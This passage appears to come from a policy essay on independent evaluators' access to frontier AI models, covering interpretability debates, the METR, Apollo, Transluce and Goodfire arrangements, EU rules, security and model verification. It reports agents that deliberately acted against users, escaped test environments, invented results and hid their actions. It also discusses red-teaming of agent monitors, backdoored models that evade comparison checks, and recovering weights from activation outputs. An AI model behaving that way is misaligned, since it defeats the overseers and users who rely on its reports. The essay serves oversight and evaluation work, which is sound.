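The evidence for these requests varies in strength. The o3 experiment is the most direct evidence that awareness changes behaviour, and it required permission to edit the model's reasoning, not access to its activations. Apollo also expects activations to be harder to suppress through training than outputs. In AuditBench, however, training against confession weakened white-box tools about as much as black-box ones. In Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, a sentence denying that there was an evaluation usually worked at least as well as steering, though it might not work on a more suspicious model.

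Apollo proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This is easier to defend because the company has already decided that the access was worth using, so nobody has to prove in advance that interpretability works.

### How much anyone can learn from internals

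The broader argument about interpretability predates these access arrangements. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers need something like a brain scan for models that would very likely find tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers could scan a model, train it to correct a fault, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. He expected the field to develop such a scan within five to ten years but feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

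Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so failing to find deception would not show that there is none. He did not expect black-box methods to be highly reliable either. He recommended using both among several defences, since each might catch something the others miss.

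In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use. They compared neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour people cannot reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They preferred to study patterns across many activations and use them to monitor or control a model. That also requires white-box access, so their objection is to how researchers use that access.

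Nanda's team later moved towards testing its work on practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a concrete problem, trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, and measuring whether interpretability improves the result. In October 2026, by contrast, the researcher Nick Cammarata claimed that networks are more readable than people had assumed, though others questioned this.

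These researchers disagree partly about how much of a network's computation people can eventually describe. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude did not capture at least a fifth of the variation in activations, and nobody knows whether a deceptive plan could go unnoticed in that part. If networks are more readable than this suggests, Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is weaker. But readable activations help an assessor only if they reveal faults that the best outside method misses, and the comparisons so far mostly support Nanda's caution.

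### What companies gave assessors before late 2026

OpenAI worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on the o3 model in 2025. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development, and the final release candidates. This does not imply white-box access, because a company can let assessors query a checkpoint without giving them its weights.

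METR (2026) lists what it received for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: interface access to the final model and a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to the scaffolding, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list does not include activations or weights. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

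Assessors still learned a good deal from text and company information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped their test environments, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

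METR staff have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. One spent three weeks on this at Anthropic, and in October 2026 METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Assessors with access to a company's monitoring software can therefore find faults in its safeguards, and a copy of the model's weights would not provide that access.

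### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers what it called employee-level access. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

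Anthropic's own evaluators have used probes and natural language autoencoders, so giving outside assessors equal tools could include giving them access to activations. The exception for architecture might make the activations harder to interpret, because assessors need to know roughly where in the computation an activation comes from. For example, an activation from a middle layer that runs once means something different from an activation from a layer that runs several times.

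Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in the excepted categories, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without permission.

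An assessor's independence also depends on who pays. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

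### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reprints much of the announcement, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's terms.

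| Assessor | Task | Access described | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Queries to checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One training run, with a second assessment still to be agreed |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Queries to selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning and rewards from training, monitoring records | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
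| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study internals during training runs to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Of the four, only Goodfire has the stated task of examining model internals, and its work is the closest to a service for OpenAI. The access described for the other three consists mostly of queries, transcripts and records. They may well see activations too, since OpenAI promises the tools each assessment needs, but the published descriptions do not commit OpenAI to providing activations.

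METR's October proposal was broader. Mother Jones reports that METR thinks outside researchers experimenting on unreleased models should ideally be able to use the company's code and systems, including its training code, much as an employee working on a similar problem could. The proposal also covers whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. According to a footnote in the announcement, this is less extensive than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

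Apollo has the most detailed published terms, and they also fall short of an employee's access. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI can withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Eight days before the announcement, Apollo had published a post on the "persistent, deep access" that embedded evaluators need, which a four-month pilot does not provide.

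Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on assessors' access to employees and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's September statement an overpromise that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

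None of these complaints concerns weights or activations. For some questions, training records matter more. Activations could at most suggest, for example, that a company had trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which has tested whether models resist being shut down, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only training records would show whether it had.

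### What evaluators can demand by law

The White House accord that OpenAI cites as a reason for its programme is voluntary. The European Union has gone further with the AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that could pose systemic risks. A signatory is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The institute's summary says that evaluators must receive adequate access, such as access to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards.

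Apollo reads the same provisions differently. It attributes the list to Appendix 3.4 and applies it to in-house evaluators, whom the company gives each kind of access "as appropriate". It asks for official guidance on what outside evaluators should receive under Appendix 3.5. If Apollo is right, a proper evaluation may need activations under the code, but outside evaluators are not clearly entitled to them. Even if the institute is right, the company and the evaluator can disagree about what access is adequate.

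Public authorities have a stronger claim to access than research groups acting on their own, which lack the powers in Article 92 of the AI Act. That article allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

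### Theft, secrets and staff time

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. Training code and data are valuable to competitors, and details of safeguards could help someone evade them. Every outside assessor with access gives attackers another organisation to target. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that somebody had later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

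Query access carries risks too. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking abilities, misconfigured an environment, which gave models internet access they should not have had. Keeping the weights on OpenAI's servers did not prevent this.

Assessments also take up the time of people who know how the systems work. Casper and colleagues say that finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months. Assessors can start sooner if the developer shares its code, but the developer then reveals more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so even a company willing to give extensive access has few to choose from.

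Other industries usually bring inspectors to the site. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. An AI company could give assessors full access in a secure room, on machines that prevent them from copying anything out. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would limit how assessors could use or share what they remember. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them. That is a fair comparison between one employee and one auditor, but each additional person with access still adds to the total risk.

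### Interfaces that return activations but not weights

With de facto white-box access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but the results that an assessor gets back may reveal them. Suppose an interface returns an activation x and also the result y of multiplying x by a weight matrix W. If the assessor collects as many independent activations as W has columns, and arranges the activations in a table X and the results in a table Y, then

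Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

Two activations and their outputs are enough to work out a two-by-two matrix W. If W turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 3), its columns are (2, 0) and (1, 3). For activations 8,000 numbers long, 8,000 suitable tokens, or roughly 6,000 words of text, would be enough in principle. Rounding would introduce errors, which a thief could reduce by collecting more activations and outputs.

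An interface that returns activations from only one layer does not offer this shortcut, and one that returns only a probe's score for each conversation reveals much less. Casper and colleagues conclude that a ban on sharing weights is insufficient, and also unnecessary because sharing a small sample of them would pose little risk. They propose a procedure for settling disputes when a developer considers a request unsafe.

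They also describe an arrangement in which assessors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and submit them to run on the real model and data. This protects the weights well, but it is awkward for an investigation in which each test depends on the result of the last. AuditBench's white-box tools had a similar limitation because their prompts were fixed.

### Checking that the inspected model is the deployed one

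Assessors who query the public product are testing the deployed system, but those who study a model in a secure room have to establish that customers receive the same one. METR's "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately differed from the public model, and early checkpoints of o3 could differ from the model that OpenAI released. Further evidence is needed to show that a finding about either version applies to the public model.

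The assessor can identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and the weights can't practically be recovered from it. The assessor computes the hash of the inspected file and later compares it with the hash of the file in use.

An outsider cannot easily tell which file is in use, because a company could hash one file and run another. Some processors can sign a statement of which program and data they have loaded, and an outsider can check the signature with the chip maker's public key. The outsider then has to trust the chip maker and the security of the data centre instead of the developer's word. The check has to cover every server that answers customers and continue after each update, because a company may replace a model or send some requests to a smaller one.

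The assessor also needs a record of the system prompt, tools, memory settings, filters and reasoning effort, because the same weights can perform very differently in different setups. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in another at the same low reasoning setting. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save computation, which changes the hash and can slightly change the answers. If customers use this compressed version, the assessor should inspect it.

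An outsider without these checks can send the same prompts to the inspected model and the public one and compare the answers. Output probabilities make the comparison much more sensitive. If the inspected model gives "Paris" a probability of 87% and the public one gives it 61%, a single prompt reveals a difference that might otherwise take many sampled answers to notice. Small differences are weak evidence that the models differ, because the same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware. This comparison would expose an outdated or substituted model, but not a version deliberately deployed with a backdoor, which could match the inspected model on every prompt the outsider can find.
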